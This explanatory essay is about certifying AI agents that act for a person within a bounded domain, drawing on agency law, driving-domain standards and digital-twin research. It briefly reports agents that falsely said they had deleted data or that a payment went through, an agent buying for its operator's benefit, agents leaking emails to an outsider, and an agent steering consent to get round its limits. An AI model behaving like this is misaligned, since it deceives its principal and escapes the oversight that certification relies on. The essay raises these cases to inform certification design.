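# Certifying AI agents that act for a person within a bounded domain

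## What it means to certify an agent that acts for someone

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps on its own. It is usually a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Some agents act for a particular person, booking travel, buying goods and sending messages in that person's name. A named body certifies such an agent by stating, based on evidence, that the agent meets specified requirements for a specified use.

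The principal is the person the agent acts for, whose wishes or interests it should serve. A proxy agent is an AI system that makes decisions or acts in the principal's name without the principal approving each decision or action. It needs a principal model, which represents the principal's wishes and may consist of rules, an interview summary, past choices or a trained model. A bounded domain is a stated set of tasks, conditions and permitted actions, outside which the agent must ask or stop. For example, a hypothetical "tariff agent" would have the sole job of switching a household's electricity tariff.

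The domain's boundary determines how much anyone can test. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates this with chess. If a chess program can perceive only the board and move only the pieces, its programmer can specify the goal completely, then test and correct the program until it plays as intended. If the program can also act beyond the board, it might distract its opponent or make illegal moves while still pursuing the goal the programmer set.

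### Tools, advisers and proxies

A spreadsheet executes an action the user specifies, such as recomputing its cells when the user changes a formula. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, contrasts this with a request to book a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and to move the dentist's appointment if the two conflict. In the second case, the user states a goal and leaves the software to decide how to achieve it, including which airline to choose and how to word the message to the dentist.

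Like a proxy, an adviser works out how to reach a goal, but a person decides whether to act on its advice. Software that only finds and lists the cheapest flights does nothing that affects a third party, so *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier anonymous draft of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, treats that case as involving no agency relationship. An adviser's bad suggestion does little harm until someone accepts it, whereas a proxy that makes the same mistake has already made the purchase.

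In practice, it can be unclear whether a decision was the user's or the agent's. People delegate to avoid checking every step, and the draft points out that a provider can ask users for approval after the fact and so recast a harmful outcome as the user's own decision. A certifier would do better to examine what the person can actually review than whether an approval button exists.

### The law of agency

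The law of agency, which governs what happens when one person acts for another, long predates software agents. In the United States, it comes mostly from state common law and from separate rules for particular trades. The usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 synthesis by the American Law Institute that influences courts but does not bind them.

An agency relationship begins when the principal consents to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The principal keeps the right of control throughout the relationship and may assess the agent's work, give new instructions, and end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority.

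Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and what the agent reasonably understands those instructions to include. Desai and Riedl give the example of an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. The document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, and the assistant picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. Since the employer named neither a carrier nor a price, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the expensive one. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, adds a $100 spending limit to the example. An assistant who then spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

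Apparent authority depends on what outsiders may reasonably believe. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president of operations, a business card and purchase orders, a seller may be able to hold the company to a large contract it never authorised. The company bears the risk because it created the appearance of authority. A seller who loses money because an agent exceeded their authority can also sue the agent under the warranty of authority.

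Agency could hardly work without these protections for third parties. If principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the others, nobody would want to deal with an agent. Likewise, an agent who conceals that there is a principal becomes a party to the contract, because the seller could rely only on the agent's ability to pay.

The agent owes the principal several duties. Loyalty means acting solely for the principal's benefit. An agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not bill the full $10,000 and keep the difference. Principals rely heavily on loyalty because they cannot spell out every wish in advance. Obedience means staying within actual authority and following lawful instructions. An agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions but must tell the principal when declining them. Care means acting with the competence normal for such work,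 and disclosure means passing on facts the principal would want to have.

### Why AI agents fit the law only in part

Lawyers and computer scientists both deal with actors whose instructions are incomplete. Implied authority in law has a rough counterpart in value alignment, the effort to make an AI system act acceptably in situations its stated objective doesn't cover. But the comparison has limits, including that software cannot consent to anything, as a legal agent must.

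Agency law assumes one principal and one agent. An AI agent involves the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built it into a product, and the user, and it may be unclear whose agent it is. If a traveller tells an airline's AI agent to book a seat for under $300, the agent may serve the traveller's purpose, but on the reading in *Agents Aren't Agents*, the traveller is at best a third party dealing with the airline.

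AI agents are also hard to penalize. Human agents behave well partly because they could lose money, reputation or liberty, and an AI system has none of these to lose. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) likewise finds it unclear how anyone could apply fines or informal social sanctions to an AI agent. Liability would have to fall on the firms and people involved with it.

Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Desai and Riedl are fairly optimistic, arguing that programmers can require software to report to its principal and leave it much less room to disobey than a human agent has. They also expect the programming interfaces through which agents reach shops and banks to stop many unauthorised acts. Cheong and colleagues are more doubtful. They cite an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names when it had removed them from only one memory file. The names were still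 in its session context, and the agent did not distinguish that file from the rest of what it could read.

The doubters have the better case on disclosure, because engineers can more easily make an agent report what it did than ensure that the report is true. The argument about interfaces holds for whatever an interface can check. A bank will decline a book purchase that exceeds the buyer's credit limit, but it cannot tell whether the buyer wanted the book.

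Desai and Riedl treat the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Cheong and colleagues similarly observe that a duty once used to assess a human agent's judgment becomes a design specification for software, which somebody has to write in advance. They add that human professions have licensing exams, malpractice cases and codes of conduct, which a court can use to determine what a competent practitioner does. AI agents have benchmarks, which rank models but don't establish what conduct is acceptable. A certificate for a bounded domain would have to supply the missing standard of conduct for that domain.

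The word "agent" can mislead. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, the legal analogy "invites misplaced reliance" because consumers come to assume that the system is their legal agent, bound by loyalty and responsibility. Under US doctrine, Cheong and colleagues write, people who delegate to an AI agent do not receive fiduciary protections and have no clear recourse when it acts against their interests. Terms of service may further narrow their remedies through arbitration clauses and liability caps. Cheong and colleagues want builders to state in their product documentation that the system is not a fiduciary. A certificate needs the same warning, arguably even more than the documentation does, because readers could easily take "certified" to mean that the system is legally answerable to them.

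### Three questions to answer separately

*Does the agent know what this person wants?* Here, an agent "knows" this if its model of the principal leads it to the right choices. Fidelity measures how closely the agent's choices match those the principal would make with the same information. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They class it as an agent exceeding its user's wishes, and note how hard it is to weigh the price of a staple against going without when bird flu has pushed up prices. On that reading, the agent misjudged what this buyer would pay for eggs, rather than malfunctioning or serving a rival interest.

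*Does it act on that knowledge reliably?* Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent behaves, as distinct from its average success. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists several errors, including an agent's report that a payment has gone through when the call to the payment service failed. The agent may have understood that the person wanted the bill paid, and the mistake may not benefit anyone else, but the bill is still unpaid and the person has no reason to check.

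*Does it act for this person and not for someone else?* Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425 but buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is competent and within the limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. An agent can also serve an outsider without any conflict of interest, if the outsider persuades it to comply. Cheong and colleagues cite agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent.

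A single overall score would hide the differences between these failures, which need different fixes. Asking the buyer better questions might have prevented the expensive egg purchase, but it would not fix the false payment report, which is an engineering fault. It also would not address the $450 purchase, for which the certifier has to find out who instructs the agent and who pays its operator.

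### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation and authorisation

People often use these words loosely, and a developer's test results can end up sounding like an official approval. The table keeps them apart.

| Term | Who does it | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone with access to the agent, often its developer | Measurements of how the agent behaves under set conditions |
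| Audit | An examiner, ideally from outside | A finding on whether systems, records and practices match stated criteria |
| Certification | A named body | A statement, based on evidence, that the agent meets stated requirements for a stated use |
| Accreditation | A higher body | Recognition that a certifier is competent and independent |
| Authorisation | The principal, or an official body where the law requires one | Permission to act |

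An evaluation can show that an agent chose correctly in 96 of 100 invented cases, but someone still has to decide which uses, if any, that score is good enough for. An audit may cover much more than the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an auditor who checks that a cloud provider has a policy of running only agents that have passed certain safety standards.

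Chan and colleagues propose tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates that other parties can inspect before they deal with an agent, much as a website's security certificate confirms who owns the domain. The certificates might cover which tools the agent can reach, how much autonomy it may exercise, or how it handles sensitive information. Chan and colleagues say a certificate should contain only claims that are feasible to know, given the state of the science, and any scheme should adopt this condition. It may rule out a useful bound on whether an agent will ever break a safety constraint. Their certificates are chiefly meant for the counterparty, though. A certificate for a proxy agent must also inform the principal, who cares less about whether the agent is safe to trade with than about whether it will choose as they would.

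Chan and colleagues use TRUSTe, later TrustArc, to show what can happen when certifiers are not accredited. The company certified the privacy practices of websites. It claimed to verify their privacy policies but often carried out no checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of certifiers and transparency about how they work.

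Authorisation is separate from quality. A household can authorise an uncertified agent at its own risk, and even a certified agent has no power to act for a household that has not authorised it. A mandate is a record of what a principal has authorised, in a form that others can verify.

Certification should produce trust that matches the agent's true capabilities, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls trust calibration. The paper cautions that AI models tend toward overconfidence even when wrong, so an agent's own assurances are a poor guide. It also notes that for high-consequence tasks, the cost of rigorous monitoring may make a human delegate cheaper, a conclusion that certification may sometimes reach.

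### The order of work

A certifier must first write a specification that defines the agent's domain and the limits of its authority. It has to list the permitted actions and the severe errors, which are mistakes identified in advance as damaging or hard to reverse. Without these lists, a tester cannot tell a failure from a legitimate choice. The specification also has to cover deferral, when the agent hands a decision back to the principal or another human instead of acting.

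The certifier next tests the principal model, because an agent that acts reliably on a wrong picture of the person only produces the wrong result more often. These tests are hardest when the principal can no longer confirm the answer, as with a patient who has lost the ability to speak. The certifier then tests the agent's conduct, decides how many trials a claim of reliability needs, and checks separately whose interests the agent serves. The steps after that are to choose a body fit to sign the certificate and, once the agent is in use, to check its authority and renew the certificate as the agent or the person changes.

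Each later step depends on the first. Open-ended delegation gives an agent authority to pursue a person's goals across tasks that nobody listed in advance. The certifier therefore cannot write a complete list, and some of the later tests have nothing definite to measure against.

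## Writing down the domain and the limits of authority

When a household tells an agent to "keep our electricity bill down", it leaves out most of what a tester would need to know. The agent could switch supplier, dispute an old bill or sign a five-year contract. A court can fill such gaps with implied authority after a dispute arises, but a certificate has to describe conduct that hasn't happened yet. So someone must settle in advance what the agent may do, under which conditions, on what information and up to what limits.

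A bounded domain lists only what the agent may do, because listing everything it must not do won't work. Riedl and Desai observe that it is impractical, if not impossible, to enumerate every acceptable behaviour or every constraint for a complex system in a complex environment. The drawback of listing only permitted actions is that the agent will sometimes decline to do something useful.

### The precedent from automated driving

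Engineers who build self-driving vehicles already work this way. They specify an operational design domain, which is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes that wording from the engineering body SAE. The conditions include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

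*OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from the automotive standards body ASAM, gives two examples of a domain. A low-speed shuttle might be limited to predefined urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system might need a four-lane divided motorway and dry weather. The domain determines which situations the vehicle may meet, so testers can derive their scenarios from it. They would test the motorway system on a snowy village street only to check whether it refuses to drive.

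The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a hierarchy of operating conditions and a format for writing down a domain. It applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of driving automation, at which a vehicle drives itself only under stated conditions. At level 5 the domain is unlimited, much as it is for an agent with open-ended delegation.

A written domain is of little use unless the vehicle can detect when it has left. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) therefore requires a fully automated vehicle to check the domain's conditions before its driving system activates, detect when one no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the domain. These conditions include rain, fog, light, lane markings and time of day. At the boundary, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place. It may move again only after its own checks or a human operator confirms that the cause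 of the stop is gone.

Under guidance from the University of York, a maker has to demonstrate that a vehicle drives safely within its operating conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the maker can't demonstrate enough safety, it may have to restrict the conditions further. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries, so it can make approval easier by narrowing them. That is legitimate as long as buyers can see how small the domain has become, so a certificate for a proxy agent should state the domain next to the result.

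The approach is spreading. In June 2026 a UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. These systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, a draft of the global rules requires makers to describe the domain's geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. The UN Regulation is still a draft. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

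Most of a car's boundary conditions are physical and can be measured with instruments, but many of a proxy agent's conditions concern a person's circumstances or legal position, which no sensor can measure. Stopping is also less simple for a proxy agent, because one that cancels an old contract and stops before signing the new one may leave its principal worse off than if it had never started. The specification should name the safe state and rule out any order of steps that leaves that state too early. For the tariff agent, the safe state is the household's existing contract, which stays in force until a new one begins.

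### A specification for the tariff agent

The tariff agent is invented, and so is every rule in this table.

| What the specification settles | Entry for the invented tariff agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Compare electricity tariffs; switch the household to another tariff |
| Operating conditions | The supplier holds a licence |
| Information | The household's meter readings, current contract and answers to questions; suppliers' current prices |
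| Spending limit | Exit fees of up to £50 |
| Time limit | At most one switch a quarter |
| Minimum benefit | A forecast saving of at least £60 a year |
| Irreversible action | Signing a contract |
| Ask first | Any contract longer than 12 months; any switch for a household that depends on medical equipment |
| Stop | Any other breach of these rules, or prices the agent cannot confirm |
| Severe errors | Switching without asking when the rules require it; signing with an unlicensed supplier |

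The permitted actions need to be written with verbs for acts that a tester can observe. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time, because the same words can cover very different acts. "Notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval. "Sort out the electricity" is just as loose, since it may mean comparing tariffs, which commits the household to nothing, or signing a binding contract.

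*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests requiring human approval where even a small chance of error is too much, as with a large irreversible payment. It also suggests barring agents from some actions altogether and having them time out periodically until a human reauthorises them. But requiring approval for every switch would defeat the purpose of delegating. The £50 cap and the 12-month limit keep the irreversible step small, so that the agent may sign alone when the likely cost of a mistake is modest and must ask otherwise.

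Naming the severe errors lets a tester count them separately from ordinary ones. An agent that miscalculates and switches a household for a saving of £50 instead of £60 has broken a rule, but the error does little harm. Switching a household that relies on a home ventilator without asking is a severe error, however much money it saves.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb express rules of this kind mathematically. Their running example is an instruction to a company's travel agent to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The agent has to settle four matters before it searches for flights. They call these matters contracts, meaning sets of conditions, not legal agreements.

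The semantic contract defines the task, including the traveller, the arrival deadline and the cabin class. The evidentiary contract defines what counts as evidence, such as the current travel policy and airline availability less than 15 minutes old. Under the procedural contract, the agent checks the policy, compares fares, places a hold if the rules allow it, and releases the hold if nobody approves the booking. The institutional contract limits the agent's authority to domestic trips in the same cabin with a fare increase below a cap. Within those limits, the agent may hold a fare and draft a notification, but it must not buy the ticket without approval.

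The delegation envelope is the set of actions that satisfy all four contracts:

$$D_t(K_t) = \{\, a \in A_t : \iota_t(a) \land \pi_t(a) \land \epsilon_t(a) \land \sigma_t(a) \,\}$$

Here $t$ is the moment of decision, included because prices and permissions change. $A_t$ is the set of actions open to the agent at that moment, and $a$ is any one of them. $K_t = (S_t, E_t, M_t, I_t)$ combines the four contracts, where $S_t$ covers the meaning of the task, $E_t$ the evidence, $M_t$ the method and $I_t$ the institutional authority. Each contract supplies one yes-or-no condition, which is semantic for $\sigma_t(a)$, evidentiary for $\epsilon_t(a)$, procedural for $\pi_t(a)$ and institutional for $\iota_t(a)$. The symbol $:$ means "such that" and $\land$ means "and". $D_t(K_t)$ is the resulting envelope.

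An action is excluded if it fails any one of the conditions, however well it does on the others. For the tariff agent, the semantic condition is that the action switches this household's electricity tariff for a forecast saving of at least £60 a year. The evidentiary condition is that the forecast uses the household's own readings and current prices. The procedural condition is that the agent has not already switched that quarter and keeps the old contract in force until the new one starts. The institutional condition covers the licence, the £50 cap and, where the rules require it, the household's consent.

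Armesto and Kolb let the agent act inside the envelope, require it to ask at the boundary, and require it to escalate or abstain outside. But the formula only sorts actions into inside and outside, so the specification has to define the boundary by stating which failures an answer from the principal can fix. Two failures qualify under the tariff agent's rules: a contract longer than 12 months and a household that depends on medical equipment.

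Three invented offers illustrate the rules. In the first, a licensed supplier offers a 12-month contract with a forecast saving of £95 a year. Leaving the current tariff costs £20, the last switch was seven months ago, and the household has just confirmed that nobody there depends on medical equipment. All four conditions hold, so the agent switches and reports what it did.

Now suppose another licensed supplier offers a saving of £140 a year on a 24-month contract, with everything else unchanged. The institutional condition fails because the household hasn't agreed to the longer term. The agent asks the household, stating the contract length and the cost of leaving early. It signs if the household says yes and keeps the current tariff if they refuse or don't reply.

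Finally, an unlicensed supplier offers a saving of £210 a year. The institutional condition fails again, but under these rules consent can't make up for the failure. The agent stops and explains why. The household may think this too strict and sign up on its own. Telling the agent to go ahead would change the specification, and the certificate would no longer cover what the agent did.

#### When the agent is unsure

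In practice an agent often has to infer whether a condition holds. It may read the contract length from a badly laid-out web page, or work out from an old message whether the household consented. Armesto and Kolb's second version of the envelope replaces certainty with a required level of confidence:

$$D_t^{\alpha}(K_t) = \{\, a \in A_t : \Pr\nolimits_t[\, \iota_t(a) \land \pi_t(a) \land \epsilon_t(a) \land \sigma_t(a) \mid h_t, K_t \,] \ge \alpha(R(a)) \,\}$$

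$\Pr_t$ is the probability, at time $t$, that all four conditions hold together. The vertical bar means "given", and $h_t$ is the history of the interaction so far. $R(a)$ scores the severity of the action's possible consequences, and $\alpha$ turns that score into the minimum probability the agent needs. Since $\alpha$ is nondecreasing, a more severe action never needs less confidence than a milder one. The superscript in $D_t^{\alpha}$ shows that the envelope depends on this threshold. The remaining symbols keep their earlier meanings.

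Suppose the tariff agent needs at least an 80% chance that all four conditions hold to send the household a comparison, and at least a 98% chance to sign a contract. If it estimates that chance at 96%, it may send the comparison but not sign. When each condition has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold can be anywhere from 96% to 99%, depending on how often they fail together. An agent that checked each condition separately against the 98% threshold could therefore sign when the joint probability is too low.

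Armesto and Kolb leave open how to estimate the probability, score the severity or set the threshold. An overconfident agent would in effect widen its own authority, so a certifier has to compare the agent's stated confidence with how often it is right, over enough trials for the comparison to be statistically reliable. Armesto and Kolb present the framework as conceptual and report no experiments, and both are executives at a company that develops related systems.

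Even so, the deterministic version is a useful format for writing rules down because it makes omissions easy to see. Readers can tell that a specification with nothing under "evidence" is incomplete, but they could miss the same omission in a general instruction to be careful. Armesto and Kolb also acknowledge that "authorized" means only that the stated policy permits an action, and that the policy itself may be bad.

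#### Rules for a series of actions

An agent can obey every rule at each step and still produce a poor result overall. Suppose the tariff agent switches at the start of every quarter, paying a £50 exit fee each time to move to a tariff £60 a year cheaper than the last. Every switch is within the rules. The household saves £15 in the first quarter, then £30, £45 and £60, for a total of £150. It pays £200 in fees, so it ends the year £50 worse off, although on a cheaper tariff.

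Armesto and Kolb add a separate condition for sequences, which covers things such as order, cumulative risk and the separation of duties. In their example, an institution lets the same person draft a payment instruction and approve payments, but not in one workflow. For the tariff agent, a yearly cap on total exit fees would be enough.

They also show that stricter conditions can only shrink the envelope if the available actions stay the same. If the household lowers its exit-fee cap from £50 to £30, the old rules already allowed every switch that the new ones allow, so the certifier need only check that the agent observes the lower cap. But giving the agent a new tool or a new kind of action can lead it to behave in ways that nobody has tested.

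### How specifications fail

The most obvious way for the rules to fail is by leaving out a case. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. A list of permitted purchases would prevent that, but the rules can also, less obviously, miss cases among the actions they permit. Suppose the household in the first tariff example is moving out in six weeks. The switch still passes every rule, but the household pays £20 to leave its old tariff and gains only about £11 before it moves.

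Shavit and colleagues suggest giving agents default preferences for these gaps, such as choosing the least disruptive action that achieves the goal and assuming that users would rather not spend money. Defaults help when the agent can see that a case is unusual, but nothing in the meter readings shows that the family is about to move. The specification writer has to think of house moves in advance and have the agent check for them.

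A specification can also fail because its measurable target is a poor substitute for what the person wants. The household wants lower bills without trouble, but the tariff agent measures a forecast saving. The forecast may assume last year's pattern of use when someone has since begun working from home. It also leaves out how the supplier treats its customers. Picking the highest forecast saving from dozens of tariffs makes the problem worse, because the highest forecast tends to be an overestimate. Comparing later bills with the forecasts would show how large the error is.

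Limits can have the same weakness. A 12-month contract that renews automatically for another 12 months satisfies the wording of the tariff agent's rule, so the rule should count automatic renewals towards the length. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent might also get round a hard-coded restriction by persuading someone else to take the forbidden step. If the tariff agent needs the household's consent to sign a 24-month contract, it could send a comparison so one-sided that consent becomes a formality. The specification should therefore set out what a request for consent must contain.

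An agent may be unable to detect some conditions even when they are clearly written down. ISO 34503 does not cover how a vehicle should monitor the conditions of its domain, though the EU regulation requires the vehicle to recognise them. A vehicle can use a sensor to detect rain, but the tariff agent has no similar way to detect medical equipment. A ventilator may look like any other appliance in the meter readings, and an answer from last year may be out of date.

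Rewriting the rule so that the agent asks only when its records mention medical equipment would make it easy to test, but the agent could then pass every test and still switch a household whose records are wrong. A better specification keeps the condition about the household itself and adds a way to check it, such as asking the household before each switch and treating no answer as unknown. This can still create what Armesto and Kolb call a contract conflict, in which one rule requires information that another forbids. For example, a privacy rule against collecting health data would prevent the tariff agent from establishing the condition. The specification's writer would have to resolve the conflict, perhaps by letting the household tick a box for "always ask us first".

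Most of these repairs add a question, and people stop reading questions when there are too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users had stopped reading. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and partway through each session it replaced the command shown in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

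Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. People might check a contract for their own home more carefully. Still, the results are a strong reason to measure whether people ever refuse a request before counting an approval button as a safeguard.

Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of minimum review times to prevent "rubber stamp" approvals, and note that frequent questions can also intrude on privacy. Armesto and Kolb would measure unauthorised actions and needless escalations together, since an agent that escalates everything is safe but unusable. The tariff agent's rules limit it to one switch a quarter but don't limit its questions, so it could ask every week if it kept finding new 24-month offers. A limit on how often it may raise long contracts would make the household more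 likely to read each request.

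## Testing whether the agent knows what the person would choose

A specification narrows an agent's choices but seldom leaves only one. Suppose two tariffs pass every rule set for the invented tariff agent. One fixes the price for 12 months and should save the household £80 a year. The other should save £110, but its price can rise. The agent must use its principal model to predict which one this household would pick. A certifier needs evidence that the model predicts this better than a guess based on households in general.

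Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on digital twins, which are language models given information about one real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Because twins mostly fill in surveys rather than sign contracts as a proxy agent does, the studies test whether the model represents the person accurately, but not whether an agent would act properly on that representation.

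### Building a model of the person

The simplest principal model is a list of the person's own rules, such as "never a variable price". The person can read the whole list, and a tester can check whether the agent follows it. But people write rules for the cases they have in mind. A household that rules out variable prices may have been thinking of a £20 saving and might gladly take the risk to save £300.

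An interview can bring out such trade-offs and the reasons behind them. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes twins that Park and colleagues built for 1,052 Americans. An AI system interviewed each person for two hours, and the researchers gave a language model the transcript, which was about 6,500 words long. But interviews miss whatever nobody thinks to bring up, and people may describe themselves as they would like to be.

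Past choices are useful evidence because the person really made them, often with money at stake. But they also reflect the options and information available at the time. A household that has stayed with one supplier for five years may be loyal, hate paperwork, or never have compared prices. All three explanations fit the record equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what the household would choose once an agent does the paperwork.

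Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples to change its internal settings. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues trained on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Such training teaches a model how people tend to choose. One household's few dozen choices are very little to train on, so the developer still has to supply the individual's details another way.

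### Setting up a fair test

The tester sets aside some of the person's real decisions before anyone builds the principal model. Otherwise the agent may succeed only because its developer has already given it the answers. The decisions should fall inside the bounded domain, and some should be hard, because almost any agent will predict that a household prefers the cheaper of two otherwise identical tariffs.

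The person and the agent need the same information in the same form. If the agent has a supplier's complaint record and the household has never seen it, a disagreement is weak evidence about the agent's fidelity. Households also make few real decisions in a domain like electricity, where they may switch suppliers only once in several years. A tester can stage choices instead, and can get the household to take them seriously by promising to carry out one of them, chosen at random.

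The resulting score means little unless the tester compares it with three others. The first is the score that random answers would earn. The second is the score of a prediction based only on demographic facts such as age, income and region. The third is how often the person repeats their own answers when asked again, perhaps two weeks later.

Suppose a household chooses between two permitted tariffs 40 times, and when given the same choices again, repeats 34 of them. Coin tosses would match about 20 of the original choices. A model with only demographic facts matches 28, and the tariff agent matches 30, or 75%. The household's own consistency is therefore six matches above the demographic prediction, and the agent's personal information has added only two of those six. With so few choices, those two could easily be luck.

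### What digital twins add to demographics

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of this kind in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built each person's digital twin by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and purchases. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including hiring algorithms, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

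They measured accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{MAD}}{\text{range}}$$

MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance between a person's answers and the twin's. The range is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the distance is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

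The second measure was the correlation, across people, between each person's answer and their twin's answer for each outcome. It is high when people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain over random answers | Correlation |
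|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 |
| Nothing (model sees only the question) | 0.734 | 28% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 32% | 0.145 |
| Full personal data | 0.748 | 32% | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 because a guess on a short scale is usually fairly close to the person's answer. That leaves 1 − 0.629 = 0.371 to gain. The full twins gained 0.748 − 0.629 = 0.119, or about 32% of the possible improvement. This slightly understates their performance, since people don't repeat their own answers perfectly either. But a model given no information about the person gained 28%, and the 0.002 difference between full data and demographics was not statistically significant.

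The extra data improved the correlation, though it stayed weak. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy. For example, two people with similar demographics might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins would answer 3 for both, so each answer is off by one point. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still leaves each answer off by one point.

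A researcher who wants to know which customers are keener on a product can use a correct ranking, but a proxy agent usually needs to get the actual amounts right. Suppose one household won't switch tariffs to save less than £80 a year, and another won't switch to save less than £140. If the tariff agent estimates these thresholds at £120 and £180, it ranks the households correctly but will still turn down a £100 saving that the first household wanted.

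The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. A certifier who tests mainly such people would overestimate the agent's accuracy for others, so the certificate should report results separately for different groups.

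Newer models may predict people's choices better, but the personal data also seem to limit accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twin data, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data plus up to 650 people's answers to the very question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Hundreds of answers about someone's personality may contain little about which job they would apply for.

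### Why 0.72 and 0.88 can both mislead

Toubia and colleagues collected the data behind these twins from 2,058 Americans, in a dataset called Twin-2K-500. Their own first test gave more favorable results. Peng and colleagues report that the twins' accuracy in that test was 0.72, or 0.88 after adjusting for people's inconsistency. The adjustment divides the twins' accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. These figures imply that people's own accuracy was about 0.82 (0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 0.88).

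The raw figure is hard to judge without knowing what guessing would score on the same questions. A score of 0.72 might be excellent if guessing scored 0.3, but it would be modest if guessing scored 0.63. Toubia and colleagues also had no twins built only from demographic data for comparison. They used well-known experiments, whose results the model may have learned in training.

Dividing by the person's consistency doesn't remove matches that happen by chance. In the invented test above, the tariff agent's 30 matches divided by the household's 34 also gives 0.88, and tossing a coin would give 0.59. The ratio also rises when the person is less consistent. Suppose a household chooses at random, picking fixed prices 70% of the time and variable ones 30%. It will agree with itself on 58% of repeated choices (0.7² + 0.3²). An agent that always picks the fixed price will match 70% of the household's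 choices, for a normalised score of about 1.2.

Normalised scores are more useful beside a baseline normalised the same way. Kinzinger and Hartmann give the interview-based twins a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. This is a real gain over the 0.74 for demographics alone. The interview-based twins scored 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to the decisions a proxy would make. Peng and colleagues add that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

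### When personal data helps

More recent work found a larger benefit from personal data. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey, using up to 766 answers from each, and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. With the model Qwen 3 in its best setup, using the full data instead of only demographics raised the correlation from 0.299 to 0.590 and accuracy from 0.717 to 0.767. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.788, but its correlation in that setup was only 0.502. A developer who could choose the measure after the test could make either model look better, so the certifier should choose it beforehand.

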